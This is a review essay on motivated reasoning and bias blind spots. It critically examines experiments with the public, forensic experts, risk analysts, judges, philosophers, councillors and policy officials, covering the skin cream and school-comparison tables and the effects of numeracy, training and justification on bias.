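Maguire and colleagues found that beliefs unrelated to politics can also affect how people read data. In October 2020 they tested 1,500 Americans with tables about COVID-19. Four of the topics were politically divisive: lockdowns, face masks, a vaccine, and hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug that Donald Trump had promoted. Democrats and Republicans did about equally well on these, whichever side the right answer favoured. Another table, which the researchers had meant to be uncontroversial, compared how common a dry cough was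 in COVID-19 and in seasonal flu. Most people answered that it was more common in COVID-19, whether or not the data supported that answer (86% across the two versions).

Kahan thinks group loyalty shapes both people's existing beliefs and their biased reading of new evidence. If he is right, researchers who adjust for those beliefs will underestimate the effect of loyalty, because the adjustment removes part of it.

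When Stagnaro and colleagues made that adjustment, the advantage for politically congenial answers fell only from 9.3 points to 8.1 (p < .001). People were also 6.1 points more likely to be right when the correct answer matched what they already believed (p = .014), so party and belief both seem to matter. Belief could still account for some of the 8.1 points, because people who reported the same position may have held it for different reasons and with different confidence.

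Numeracy did not strengthen the effect of political fit (interaction = −0.02, p = .548) or of prior belief (interaction = 0.007, p = .801). Tappin and Rand's result for prior belief goes against what they suggested in 2021.

Yu and Opfer (2024), in *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data*, found something like what Tappin and colleagues had proposed. They gave Kahan's original problems to 1,000 American online volunteers. The gap was wider among more numerate people when they sorted the volunteers by their earlier attitude to the question, but not when they sorted them by political identity.

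However, only 496 of these people saw the gun problem. Yu and Opfer also registered their plan after collecting and analysing data from 429 participants, so registration gave less protection than usual against choosing an analysis because it gives the desired result. The result from the larger random sample deserves more weight, but the two teams measured prior belief differently, and the question is still unresolved.

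### Easier tables

If numerate people stop at their first impression of the data when they like the answer it suggests, the partisan gap should mostly disappear when the right answer is obvious at a glance. Several teams have made the problem easier, mainly to find a remedy, and their results are also evidence about the cause.

The latest of these experiments appear in *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases* (Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues, 2025), which studies "knowledge resistance", the rejection of well-founded facts. In the first experiment, 974 people in Britain saw either the skin cream problem or a table about German towns that had made it easier to open Muslim prayer rooms. Those who saw the table had to judge whether support for Islamic extremism had risen or fallen in these towns compared with others. The researchers measured ideology with a questionnaire on right-wing authoritarianism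 and compared the highest and lowest scorers, 323 people in all.

On the first try, the low scorers were right 70.5% of the time when extremism had fallen and 52.3% when it had risen. The high scorers were right 30.6% of the time when it had fallen and 53.7% when it had risen. Numeracy improved accuracy but didn't make this ideological pattern stronger. However, only 165 of the 323 people saw the prayer room problem, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect of numeracy.

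On the skin cream problem, high scorers were right 67.9% of the time over two tries when the cream had helped, but only 36.0% when it had done harm. That gap is bigger than the one among high scorers who got the prayer room problem, though people presumably have no ideological opinion about skin cream. Some of what looks like ideology in groups this small may have another cause.

Everyone then saw the same problem again, with a written explanation of how to work out the percentages. Accuracy improved, but the bias shrank only a little. Gustafsson and colleagues suspect that many people didn't read the explanation properly, since there was no penalty for a wrong answer. In a second experiment, with 1,004 other people, they printed the percentages in the table, and the bias fell substantially.

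Yu and Opfer drew the numbers as shaded lines of equal length instead of a table, so that people could compare the proportions by eye. Accuracy was 75% higher in relative terms than with the table. The lines helped whether the data supported people's political views, contradicted them or had nothing to do with politics, so they probably worked by making the arithmetic easier.

Ballarini and Sloman asked some of their students, before answering, to choose the best interpretation of the data from a list that included the correct comparison of rates. Among the more numerate students, the advantage for congenial problems was 3 points with the list and 25 without it. These students could apparently recognise the right method even when they disliked the answer it gave. Less numerate students got fewer answers right with the list than without it. The groups were tiny, but the result fits Mercier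 and Sperber's idea that people judge arguments better than they produce them.

These results are roughly what we would expect if people were failing to do the calculation rather than twisting a result they had understood. One exception is an American experiment from 2020, which Gustafsson and colleagues discuss. Participants who got numbers that were much easier to compare solved more of the problems, but the partisan gap hardly shrank. The gap was also no wider among numerate participants.

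Because of an oversight, comparing the two numbers in the top row of the tables in that experiment always led to the right answer. People who got problems wrong when the right answer conflicted with their views therefore can't have been misled by that shortcut. They may have answered from what they already believed, or seen the right answer and declined to give it. Kahan's explanation, that people stop too early when a first glance suggests an answer they like, doesn't cover either case.

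### How much of the original claim survives

Most of the teams that found no effect of numeracy still found that people read data more accurately when it suited their politics. The difference was about 9 percentage points in the random sample of Americans. It was about 19 points in an experiment on refugee intake by Lind and colleagues, where 69.3% of people answered correctly when the correct answer suited their politics and 50.5% did when it didn't. Liberals show this bias too. A 2022 study by Guay and Johnston, which Briggs, Donnelly and colleagues later re-examined, found little evidence that conservatives are more prone to it.

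The distortion isn't automatic, however. Maguire and colleagues found none on masks or lockdowns in the last week of October 2020, just before a presidential election, when the parties were bitterly divided over both. The experiments also don't show how much of the distortion comes from wanting a conclusion and how much from already believing it. The 8.1 points that remained after Stagnaro and colleagues adjusted for belief are the best evidence that wanting plays some part.

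The claim about skill has much weaker support, mainly an imprecise estimate from 2013 and a replication by the same researchers. The study closest to what they described as a fair test found an interaction of almost exactly zero. Numeracy might still widen the gap on some issue, or might have done so in 2013, but there is no good reason to expect it to do so in general.

Numeracy didn't narrow the gap either. In the 2022 sample, numerate people were right more often than others about both congenial and uncongenial data, but the difference in accuracy between the two was as large for them as for anyone else. This result counts against both the science comprehension thesis and Kahan's alternative. It fits better with Stanovich, who expects abler people to be about as one-sided as others unless something prompts them to set their opinions aside.

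## Studies of professional experts and their view of their own bias

Numeracy is a general skill, and few of the people in those experiments worked with crime statistics for a living. Fingerprint examiners, judges and government risk analysts have each practised one kind of judgment for years, and their professions expect them to be impartial. This might make them less biased in their own field, or only more confident that they are impartial.

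### What experts say about themselves

Kukucka and colleagues (2017) surveyed 403 forensic examiners, who analyse physical evidence such as fingerprints for criminal investigations. Of these, 71% thought bias was a concern in forensic science, 52% in their own specialty, and 26% in their own judgments. More experienced examiners gave much the same answers as newer ones.

The drop from 52% to 26% is weaker evidence of the blind spot than the students' ratings, because it could have occurred even if no examiner was wrong. If one examiner in ten were biased and every examiner knew which ones, all of them would say that bias is a concern in their specialty, but only 10% would say that it is a concern in their own work.

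The 37% of examiners who said their own judgments were 100% accurate are harder to defend. Their claim is about accuracy, so it suggests overconfidence rather than a blind spot. When two prints come from the same finger and one examiner has said so, a second examiner agrees only about 87% of the time. Most disagreements aren't outright errors, since examiners can differ on whether a print is clear enough to decide. But an examiner seldom learns for certain whether she was right in a real case, so she could work for twenty years without finding out how often she is wrong.

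Zapf and colleagues (2018) put similar questions to 1,099 forensic mental health evaluators, the psychologists and psychiatrists who assess people for the courts. Most were concerned about bias in their field, and more of them saw it in their peers' judgments than in their own. More experienced evaluators were less likely to call bias a concern in their own work. Experience may have made them less biased, but the survey did not measure how biased anyone was. In both surveys, most respondents believed they could reduce bias by trying to ignore their expectations. Fewer than half of the forensic examiners supported blind testing, which keeps potentially misleading information from the examiner.

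Academic researchers also think well of themselves. Lindkvist, Koppel and Tinghög (2024), in *Bounded research ethicality*, invited 33,290 researchers at Swedish universities to take part in a survey, and 11,050 did. The researchers read eight rules of good practice, such as reporting methods and results openly and judging other people's research fairly. They then rated how well they followed these rules compared with others in their field, and how well their field did compared with other fields:

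| | Less than others | As much as others | More than others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oneself, compared with one's field | Under 1% | 55% | 44% |
| One's field, compared with other fields | 8% | 63% | 29% |

Lindkvist and colleagues conclude that the researchers' beliefs are inflated, because a majority of a group can't be better than its median. But only 44% claimed to be better than their peers. The average rating is more convincing evidence. It was 4.65 on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant "as much as other researchers". If a point on the scale means the same to everyone, the correct average for the whole profession is 4. The people who didn't respond could account for the difference only if they really were about a third of a point worse than average. That is possible, since less careful researchers may be more likely to ignore a survey about ethics.

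A researcher could also follow all eight rules and still interpret her data in favour of her own theory. Her answer about her conduct would then be accurate but tell us little about her bias. To test for bias, someone has to change a feature of the case that shouldn't affect an expert's judgment and see whether the judgment changes.

### Fingerprint examiners and their old cases

In the early 2000s the psychologist Itiel Dror wanted to test whether fingerprint examiners would stand by their own past decisions if they heard a different story about the case. Pacific Standard's *Bias and the Big Fingerprint Dust-Up* reports that David Charlton, who supervised a British police fingerprint laboratory, was certain the examiners would and urged Dror not to waste his time. They ran the test anyway, with five experienced examiners who had agreed to take part without knowing when it would come.

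Each of five fingerprint examiners received a pair of prints that he had declared a match about five years earlier. He wasn't told this, and a colleague said the prints were the pair that the FBI had wrongly matched after the 2004 Madrid train bombings. According to The Psychologist, only one examiner still called his prints a match. Three said theirs didn't match, and one said he couldn't decide.

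The study had only five participants and no comparison group, so it can't show how large the effect usually is. The story was also an unusually strong hint that practically told the examiners the answer. Doubting a match after hearing that the FBI had withdrawn it would be sensible outside the laboratory, but a court usually wants an examiner to report what the prints show, so that it can weigh this against the other evidence. If the story has affected the examiner's conclusion, the court may count the same information twice.

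Dror and Charlton (2006), in *Why Experts Make Errors*, used more ordinary information. Six fingerprint experts each re-examined eight pairs of prints from their own past cases, making 48 decisions in total. For 24 of these, the experts heard something that pointed away from their earlier decision, such as that the suspect had confessed or had been in custody at the time of the crime. For the other 24, they heard nothing. They changed 4 of the decisions with misleading information and 2 of those without it.

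This study can't prove by itself that context biases fingerprint experts, though writers often cite it as proof. Even if the misleading information had no effect and the six changes were spread at random among the 48 decisions, at least four would fall in the misleading half about a third of the time. The study is better evidence that experts are inconsistent. Only two of the six experts repeated all their earlier decisions, and two of the changes happened when nobody had tried to mislead them. In the terms used earlier, this is variance rather than bias, but it is still a problem for an examiner who claims to be right 100% of the time.

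### Forensic evaluators and the side that hires them

Forensic psychologists and psychiatrists often assess how dangerous an offender is, and in many American courts the prosecution and the defence each hire their own. The psychologists Daniel Murrie and Marcus Boccaccini found that experts' scores in Texas cases tended to favour the side that hired them. But lawyers may choose experts whose views suit them, and experts may choose which side to work for. In *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, Neal (2016) surveyed 206 forensic psychologists and found that those who opposed the death penalty more strongly were more willing to work for the defence in capital cases. Court records alone therefore can't show whether being hired by one side changes an expert's judgment.

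Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, randomly assigned forensic evaluators to the prosecution or the defence. They offered free training in two common risk measures to evaluators who agreed to return a few weeks later and score case files for pay. Of the 118 who took the training, 108 returned. Each met a lawyer, who spent about 15 minutes describing the case as if he worked for the assigned side. All then scored the same three offenders, and some scored a fourth. Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* reports that the evaluators earned $100 a file and that only four of them guessed that the case was fake.

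One of the measures was the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised, which gives a score from 0 to 40. For each of the three main offenders, evaluators who thought they were working for the prosecution gave scores about three points higher on average than those who thought they were working for the defence. The largest standardised difference was 0.85. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen prosecution expert would then give a higher score than a randomly chosen defence expert about 73% of the time, compared with 50% if the two groups scored alike.

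The researchers also compared every possible pair of opposing experts. In 29% of pairs, the prosecution expert's score was more than six points higher. Boccaccini said that ordinary error should produce this in fewer than 3% of pairs. Six points could matter a great deal in court, where evaluators often treat a score of 30 or more as a sign of psychopathy.

The gap was smaller on the other measure, the Static-99, which relies more on facts such as an offender's age and criminal record. This suggests that evaluators are less affected by who hires them when the scoring rules leave less room for judgment. More experienced evaluators were affected as much as less experienced ones. Neither an evaluator's specialty nor their attitude to sex offenders made a detectable difference.

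It is less clear why the evaluators' scores differed. The pay was the same for both sides, so nobody earned more by giving a score that favoured their side, although some may have hoped for more work from the same lawyer. They may have wanted to help the team they had joined, which would be motivated reasoning. Or the lawyer's talk may have given them a first impression that they then looked for evidence to support, even if they didn't want either side to win. The experiment also had no group working for a neutral court, so it can't show whether the prosecution's experts scored too high, the defence's too low, or both.

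Murrie told UVA Health, in *Bias in the courtroom*, that for years he would have said of his profession, "We really are unbiased, because we're required to be." After the experiment, he and Boccaccini sent the participants their scores. According to Pacific Standard, most still thought that other kinds of evaluators were the ones vulnerable to bias. Public-sector evaluators suspected private practitioners, and older and younger evaluators suspected each other.

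This is the blind spot in a group with a demonstrated bias, but the evidence is Murrie's description in an interview, not a measured result. No evaluator could have learned from her scores that she was biased, because each had worked for only one side. A prosecution expert with high scores might just be a strict scorer who would have given the same scores for the defence. *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them*, a press release from the Association for Psychological Science, adds that not every expert scored in a biased way, so any evaluator could hope to be one of the exceptions.

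Later research has mostly supported the finding about scores, though some studies have not. Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, describe similar patterns in Canadian experts' psychopathy scores. They also describe two sets of experiments on judging whether a witness's statement is credible. In one set, letters from the defence or the prosecution swayed people playing the part of an expert, but in the other, such letters had no detectable effect.

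Otzipka and Volbert then ran their own experiment on this in Germany, with 159 people who knew how to assess credibility. Participants read a summary of a child sexual abuse case after learning that the defence, the alleged victim's side or the court had hired them. Their ratings of the credibility of the alleged victim's statement didn't differ significantly between the three groups. But when they selected the evidence that mattered, those hired by the defence emphasised points against the statement more than those hired by the alleged victim's side did.

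This result fits Kunda's account, in which wanting a particular answer affects what people bring to mind before it affects what they conclude. It may also mean that the bias is too weak to change a conclusion when the task is structured and nobody meets a lawyer in person. An expert who gives a balanced rating but lists mainly one side's evidence could still mislead a court. More than half of the participants were still students, and only ten were certified specialists in legal psychology, so the experiment is weaker evidence about working experts than Murrie's.

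### National risk analysts

Many governments ask experts to estimate the probability and harm of disasters such as floods, pandemics and terrorist attacks. Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts*, tested such experts at a conference in a European country that they agreed not to name. The analysts had just finished the country's five-yearly risk assessment. Seventy-one took part and 56 gave usable answers, more than half of all the country's national risk analysts. The researchers compared them with 118 master's students on risk-related courses, 116 of whom gave usable answers.

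The test of confirmation bias used two kinds of problem. One was like the earlier puzzle about which cards to turn over to test a rule. In the other, people had to test a possible cause. For example, suppose a town has raised its dyke, dredged its river and set up a warning system, and then gets through a flood with little damage. Someone who thinks the dyke made the difference should look for a town that did the other two things but didn't raise its dyke. Someone with confirmation bias prefers to look at another town that raised its dyke. Some problems were about national risks and others about everyday matters. The score was the share of problems on which a person chose the biased answer.

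Nobody had a stake in these answers, so the test measured unmotivated confirmation bias. An analyst could do well on it and still be less critical of a report that supported her minister's policy.

The analysts showed less confirmation bias than the students on both risk problems and everyday ones. Heerma van Voss and colleagues had expected them to do better only on the risk problems, since expertise usually helps little outside its own field. The difference was equivalent to a d of about 0.8, so the average student was more biased than roughly four fifths of the analysts. The analysts were still far from unbiased. Their average bias score never fell below 0.35 on either kind of problem, even after training, and the students' never fell below 0.45.

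The researchers suggest that experience and expertise reduce bias more widely than psychologists had thought. They may be right, but the analysts differed from the students in many other ways. A ministry had selected them, they had more education, and nearly half said they already knew about cognitive biases, compared with a tenth of the students. The difference in bias remained after the researchers adjusted for these things and for age. But the analysts were 43 years old on average and nearly all the students were in their early twenties, so statistical adjustment can do little about age. People who become risk analysts may also have been better at such problems to begin with.

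The researchers also measured the blind spot, using the 14-item scale and a new version about national risks. They had predicted that the analysts would have the larger blind spot, because their professional standing depends on being accurate, but the two groups scored about the same. On a scale from −6 to 6, the analysts' averages were all at least 0.97 and the students' were all at least 0.89. The analysts had some reason to think themselves less biased than the average person, since they did better than the students, but the students claimed about as much.

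Within each group, people with larger blind spots were neither more nor less biased on the problems. None of the correlations among the analysts was above 0.09. The sample of analysts was small, so the true correlation could plausibly have been about 0.3 in either direction. The measure of confirmation bias was also rough. Two of its parts had reliabilities of 0.67 and 0.52, where 1 means the items all measure the same thing without error. Random error in a score weakens its measured correlation with other things. With reliabilities of 0.6 for bias and 0.8 for the blind spot, a true correlation of 0.30 would appear as about 0.21. The larger student group showed no relation either, so a strong one looks unlikely.

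The paper's methods section reports that people's blind-spot scores for everyday matters and for national risks correlated at 0.91, while their confirmation-bias scores for the two subjects correlated at only 0.19. People who considered themselves less biased than others about everyday matters almost always thought the same about national risks, but those who made few errors on one set of problems could easily make many on the other. The low reliability of the problems explains some of this contrast. The rest fits the earlier finding from Mandel and colleagues that people seem to have an overall impression of how biased they are, rather than a sense of which errors they avoid.

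Between two rounds of testing, all participants had about 40 minutes of training. They heard a short lecture on cognitive biases, then worked through a business case in which a racing team has to decide whether to race after a series of engine failures. The case is based on NASA's decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986. People tend to study the races in which the engine failed and forget to ask about the races in which it didn't.

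Both groups showed less confirmation bias afterwards, and the analysts improved about as much as the students. Blind-spot scores also fell a little. But the people whose blind spots shrank most weren't the ones whose confirmation bias fell most, so someone could apparently improve on one measure without improving on the other.

The experiment had no group that took both tests without the training, so people may have done better the second time because they had practised on similar problems an hour or so earlier. Half of them got one set of problems first and half got the other, which rules out an easier second set as the explanation, but not practice. The second test also came straight after a lesson on the mistake it measured, and nobody checked whether the analysts' next risk assessment was any better.

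### Judges and philosophers

Judges have to apply the law the same way to people they like and people they dislike. *“Ideology” or “Situation Sense”?* (Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues, 2016) tested whether they can, using 253 sitting judges and 800 members of the public. Both groups were divided along cultural lines on climate change, the legalisation of marijuana and other disputed issues. The researchers gave them problems about how to interpret a statute and changed a detail that should not have affected the answer.

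In one problem, Kahan and colleagues asked people whether an officer had broken the law by passing information to a family-counselling centre. Some read that the centre supported abortion rights, and others that it opposed abortion. The researchers compared members of the public who held egalitarian, individualist values with those who held hierarchical, communitarian ones. When the centre supported abortion rights, 52% and 53% of the two groups found a violation. When it opposed abortion, the gap widened, and 60% of the egalitarian individualists found a violation.

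The judges' answers didn't follow their cultural values in this way, and neither did those of 217 lawyers. But 284 law students were nearly as biased as the public. Law students are presumably about as good at reasoning tests as lawyers were at their age, so general ability alone probably doesn't explain why the lawyers were less biased. Kahan and colleagues think that legal training and practice teach people which features of a case count, and that this protects them from bias when they reason about law.

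The protection seems narrow, since the same judges were as divided as anyone on climate change. It may also be less complete than it looks. If the judges split evenly between two versions of a problem and two opposing outlooks, each of the four groups would have about 63 people. The margin of error on the difference between the gaps would be roughly 25 percentage points for a single problem, so a modest bias could go undetected, and the public's own bias in the counselling problem was modest. The judges also knew they were answering questions for researchers. A judge may care much more about who wins a real case about abortion.

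In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise, and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) tested whether studying arguments and consistency for a living protects philosophers from bias. They used two problems that most of the philosophers would have known. In one, a disease threatens 600 people. One programme will save 200 of them for certain, and the other has a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. Most people choose the first programme. But if they read that 400 people will die under the first programme, which is the same outcome, most choose the second.

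The other problem was the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five people and someone can save them by causing the death of one. In some versions she diverts the trolley onto a track where one person is standing, and in others she pushes someone in front of it. People often judge one kind of version differently if they have just considered the other.

The wording and order of the problems affected the philosophers at least as much as they affected academics from other fields. The researchers made some participants wait before answering and encouraged them to think about other versions and descriptions of the problem, but this didn't help. Philosophers who said they already had a stable opinion were swayed as much as the rest. Schwitzgebel and Cushman stress in an earlier draft, *Professional Philosophers’ Susceptibility to Order Effects and Framing Effects*, that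 this was also true of those who claimed expertise on these issues.

They had found in 2012 that the order of the cases also affected which general moral principles philosophers endorsed afterwards. A philosopher who had just judged two cases alike, partly because of their order, might reject a principle that treats them differently. She could then defend her verdicts with a principle she had adopted because of them. This is close to what Mercier and Sperber would expect of people who are good at finding reasons.

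Order and framing effects are failures of consistency rather than motivated reasoning, since a philosopher gains nothing by preferring an outcome described as 200 lives saved to the same outcome described as 400 lost. Philosophers have less help avoiding these effects than judges have avoiding favouritism. A judge who reads about an anti-abortion centre can see which detail she is supposed to ignore, and has practised ignoring such details throughout her career. A philosopher who reads only one description of the disease problem gets no such clue. She has also had no feedback from earlier cases, because nobody can show her that her verdict on a runaway trolley was wrong.

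## Experiments with politicians and policy officials

Voters choose politicians partly for their political loyalties, while judges have to set theirs aside at work. Policy officials fall between the two, because civil services usually require them to be impartial but they spend their careers on questions that divide the parties. Researchers have tested politicians and policy officials with variations on the skin cream problem, in which people have to convert counts into percentages before they can compare them.

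### Danish councillors and the two schools

In November 2014, the political scientist Martin Baekgaard and four colleagues invited all 2,445 of Denmark's city councillors to take a survey, and 954 did. Danish councils run schools, elder care and many other services, and councillors often disagree about whether private companies should provide them. The researchers asked for their opinions on this. Later in the survey, they showed some of the councillors a table of how many parents were satisfied and dissatisfied with each of two schools, and asked which school performed better. The table gave only the counts, which worked out to 84% of parents satisfied at one school and 75% at the other. The other councillors got the same sort of problem about road maintenance.

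Some councillors saw the suppliers labelled "public" and "private", and others saw them labelled A and B. The ranges below cover both topics, with either supplier doing better:

| Labels | Councillor's opinion of private provision | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | Any | 73–77% |
| Public and private | Most in line with the right answer | 84–98% |
| Public and private | Most at odds with the right answer | 38–61% |

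The last two rows are a statistical model's estimates for people at the ends of the opinion scale, so most councillors would have been less biased than that. But about a quarter of all the councillors were at the end that most favoured public provision.

The results with neutral labels rule out the possibility that councillors who liked private companies were simply better at percentages. Such councillors would have done well when the private school came out ahead, which would have looked like bias, but they would also have done well with schools A and B, where councillors' opinions made no significant difference. In three of the four comparisons, opinions mattered significantly more once councillors knew which supplier was public. In the fourth, the difference was in the same direction but could have been due to chance.

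Two years later the researchers gave the same problems to 1,006 other Danish citizens. Their answers to the school problems followed their opinions much as the councillors' had, but the researchers detected no such effect for the road problems. Overall, the two groups didn't differ significantly.

This is good evidence that the councillors' opinions distorted how they read the table, but as in Kahan's experiment, the cause could be prior belief rather than desire. A councillor might have visited many excellent public schools and answered from memory. Baekgaard and colleagues think motivated reasoning is more likely, because they told participants to use only the information shown and said it was fictitious. Those instructions make answering from memory less likely but don't rule it out.

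### More evidence, and having to give reasons

In a third experiment, the councillors compared a public and a private rehabilitation centre, using results for one, three or five kinds of injury. For each kind of injury, one centre succeeded about 83% of the time and the other about 75%. The researchers expected more evidence to make the right answer easier to identify.

When the private centre was better, the gap in accuracy between councillors who most liked that answer and those who least liked it grew from 28 percentage points with one injury to 50 with five. The gap also grew when the public centre was better, but not significantly. Most of the change came from councillors who liked the right answer and found it more often, while those who disliked it did about as badly as before.

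More evidence also meant more arithmetic, since five injuries require ten percentages instead of two. A councillor who gave up on the arithmetic and relied on the label would answer correctly whenever the result suited her, which could explain some of the wider gap. Among citizens, the amount of evidence made no detectable difference. But its effect didn't differ significantly between citizens and councillors, so the experiment doesn't show that politicians cope worse with long reports than other people.

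Christensen and Moynihan tested another possible remedy, which was to make people justify their answers. Earlier studies, mostly of students and other members of the public, had found that this makes people more careful. The researchers gave 889 councillors and 2,109 members of the public a similar table about two suppliers of elder care. They told some people beforehand that they would have to write an argument suitable for someone who thought the other supplier was better. The estimates for people at the two ends of the opinion scale were:

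| | Right when the answer suited them | Right when it didn't | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Councillors, no justification | 92% | 57% | 35 |
| Councillors, justification | 98% | 44% | 54 |
| Public, no justification | 83% | 32% | 51 |
| Public, justification | 81% | 47% | 34 |

Having to give reasons made the councillors rely more on their opinions. It seems to have made the public rely less on theirs, but the evidence for this was weaker (p = 0.09). The difference between the two groups' reactions was statistically significant.

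The councillors were making an effort. In a separate experiment two years later, people clicked on boxes to see how two schools had done on five measures. Councillors who expected to justify their answer spent 29.3 seconds reading the boxes, compared with 24.3 seconds for the others. Members of the public also read for slightly longer. This fits Kunda's account, in which people can also put extra effort into building a case for the answer they want.

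Christensen and Moynihan considered two explanations for why politicians react differently. People with firmer opinions may go into politics, or politicians may learn on the job to defend a position because voters punish them for changing their minds. The members of the public who became less biased were those with a strong interest in politics, who should have reacted like councillors if the first explanation were right. Having to give reasons increased bias among councillors who had served for at least five years but had no detectable effect on those first elected a year earlier.

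Learning on the job is a plausible explanation, but the test of it is weak. Only 39% of the councillors were new, so an effect would have been harder to detect among them. Experienced councillors may also have kept getting elected because they never wavered. Both teams invited every Danish councillor at about the same time, so they probably studied many of the same people. The finding about justification needs to be repeated in another country before anyone concludes that politicians in general react this way.

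### Staff at the World Bank and the British aid ministry

Unlike councillors, the staff who prepare policy at the World Bank and at Britain's Department for International Development (DfID) had a formal duty to be impartial. *Biased Policy Professionals* (Banuri, Dercon and Gauri, 2019) reports on a survey that 2,053 World Bank staff and 825 DfID staff answered. Of these, 2,689 worked on a problem that used the counts from Kahan's skin cream study. A fifth of the staff read that the counts came from a skin cream trial. The others read that they showed whether the incomes of the poorest 40% had risen or fallen in places that raised the minimum wage.

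Sixty-five percent of participants got the skin cream problem right, but only 45% got the minimum wage problem right, which is worse than guessing. Banuri and colleagues take this drop as a sign of bias. But bias should help people who like the right answer as well as hurt those who don't, so it wouldn't necessarily lower the average. The minimum wage problem also involved a more complicated situation, with local reforms and businesses that could move their money elsewhere, so some of the drop may be due to its difficulty.

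Better evidence of bias is that staff with strong views on income inequality made more mistakes when the data conflicted with those views. The staff also said whether they thought incomes should be more equal or that larger differences were needed as an incentive. When the data showed that a higher minimum wage had reduced poor people's incomes, those most in favour of equality were 6.3 percentage points less likely to be right than people in the middle. When the data showed the opposite, those most in favour of larger differences were 7.2 points less likely to be right than the middle group. These effects are modest, and much smaller than the Danish ones. The same opinions had no detectable effect on answers about the skin cream, though far fewer people did that problem.

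People with economics degrees were about 7 points more accurate than others, and people who scored higher on a test of cognitive reflection were also more accurate. But the drop in accuracy from the skin cream question to the minimum wage question was not detectably smaller among economists, or among staff who worked on poverty. Training seems to have helped with the arithmetic without giving extra protection against bias on the policy question.

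The staff also answered a slightly reworded version of the problem about a disease and two programmes that Schwitzgebel and Cushman gave to philosophers. When the problem described lives saved, 22% chose the risky treatment, compared with 65% when it described deaths. The version about lives saved didn't say that everyone else would die, so part of this difference may come from staff reasonably assuming that some of the others might survive.

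The World Bank's *Policy professionals can't defeat their own biases* describes another test, about a $500 million project that was unlikely to achieve anything. When 30% of the money had been spent, the staff put the chance that they would spend the rest at 40% on average. When 70% had been spent, they put it at 49%. They also thought their colleagues were more likely than themselves to keep spending. This resembles the blind spot, although some of them may have known from experience that their organisation rarely cancels projects. The difference between 40% and 49% isn't purely sunk-cost bias either, because finishing the project would cost $350 million in the first case and only $150 million in the second.

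Banuri and colleagues tested whether discussion helps by giving similar problems to 81 DfID economists at a retreat. The economists answered alone in the morning, and in the afternoon 39 pairs discussed the same problems and answered together. Accuracy on the table problems rose by 12%, and the World Bank's summary reports that the sunk-cost effect disappeared. The effect of describing the disease in terms of lives or deaths didn't shrink. Banuri and colleagues suggest that talking helps when a problem has a right answer that people recognise once they hear it.

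If half the economists had been right on their own, and each pair had adopted the right answer whenever either partner had it, about 75% of pairs would have been right. The 12% improvement was much smaller than this would imply. The economists had also seen the problems a few hours earlier, so they might have done better in the afternoon even without discussion. The results are encouraging, but the experiment was too small to show how well discussion works.

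### Officials who mostly got it right

Migchelbrink, Raymaekers and colleagues (2024), in *Public officials' motivated reasoning and their interpretation of policy information*, found little sign of motivated reasoning among 438 civil servants in the Flemish government in Belgium. In a preregistered adaptation of the Danish experiment, the civil servants had to recommend a public or a private organisation to provide a service. They were right 89% of the time when the private one had done better and 95% when the public one had. With neutral labels, they were right about 89% of the time. These differences weren't statistically significant, and neither was the effect of the civil servants' opinions when they could see which organisation was private.

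Migchelbrink and colleagues suggest that officials may still be slightly biased against private organisations. They base this on a comparison with people who saw neutral labels such as "organisation A". In that group, those who favoured the public sector did unusually badly. That result was probably due to chance, because opinions about the public sector can't have biased anyone against "organisation A". When a private organisation had done better, the officials who favoured the public sector were, if anything, more often right.

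This experiment couldn't have detected a small bias. The 221 people who saw the real labels made only 18 mistakes in total, too few to show reliably who makes them. But a bias as large as the Danish councillors' would probably have been visible. Telling some civil servants that politicians were taking a strong interest in their advice made no detectable difference.

The civil servants may have done better because the task resembled their job, as Kahan and colleagues think happened with judges. They may also have been better with numbers than the Danish councillors, who made more mistakes even with neutral labels. The 28% who replied were volunteers, and they may have been the ones who enjoy working with data. Professional impartiality doesn't always prevent motivated reasoning, though. Migchelbrink and colleagues describe a study by Lerusse and Van de Walle that found about as much of it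 in public officials as in local politicians.

### Whether officials are worse than the public

Several comparisons suggest that politicians are about as biased as the people who elect them, even when they know more. In *More Accurate, But No Less Polarized* (2021), Lee, Nyhan and colleagues asked 743 American state and local officials, three quarters of them elected, and 2,000 members of the public about disputed facts, such as how many illegal votes people had cast in 2016 and how much of federal income tax the richest 1% pay. The officials were more accurate on average than the public on all eight topics. But Republican and Democratic officials were generally as far apart as Republicans and Democrats in the public, and further apart on voter fraud.

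Stagnaro and colleagues similarly found that numeracy improved people's accuracy without narrowing the political gap. However, Lee and colleagues measured what people already believed, not how they judged new evidence. Officials might have read different newspapers or listened to different colleagues, which could keep the parties' beliefs different even if everyone fairly weighed what they read and heard.

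In *The Democratic Dilemma among Elites* (2025), Adam Zelizer, Patricia Kirkland and Elizabeth Dorssom compared legislators' estimates of what bills would cost the government with the public's. The legislators' estimates were inaccurate and biased. Expert research improved them, but the legislators didn't know more, learn more or reason better than the public. But by the time they voted, their beliefs appeared to be accurate. The researchers credit the legislature's procedures rather than its members' abilities. If they are right, testing politicians alone at a computer may make their decisions look worse than they are.

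Politicians do respond to good evidence. *Do policymakers listen to evidence or their own biases?*, published by Good Authority, describes an experiment in which Daniel Bergan and three colleagues showed 232 elected local officials in the United States either strong or weak research on policies such as rent control and cash payments to poor people. Strong research raised support for a policy by about one point on a seven-point scale, while weak research barely changed it. Conservatives were harder to persuade about cash payments even when the research was strong, but ideology made little difference to how officials judged the evidence on two of the other policies. These results are compatible with the Danish ones, because officials can change their views in the direction the evidence supports and still be biased if they change them more for evidence they like. But the results count against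 the idea that politicians just ignore evidence they dislike.

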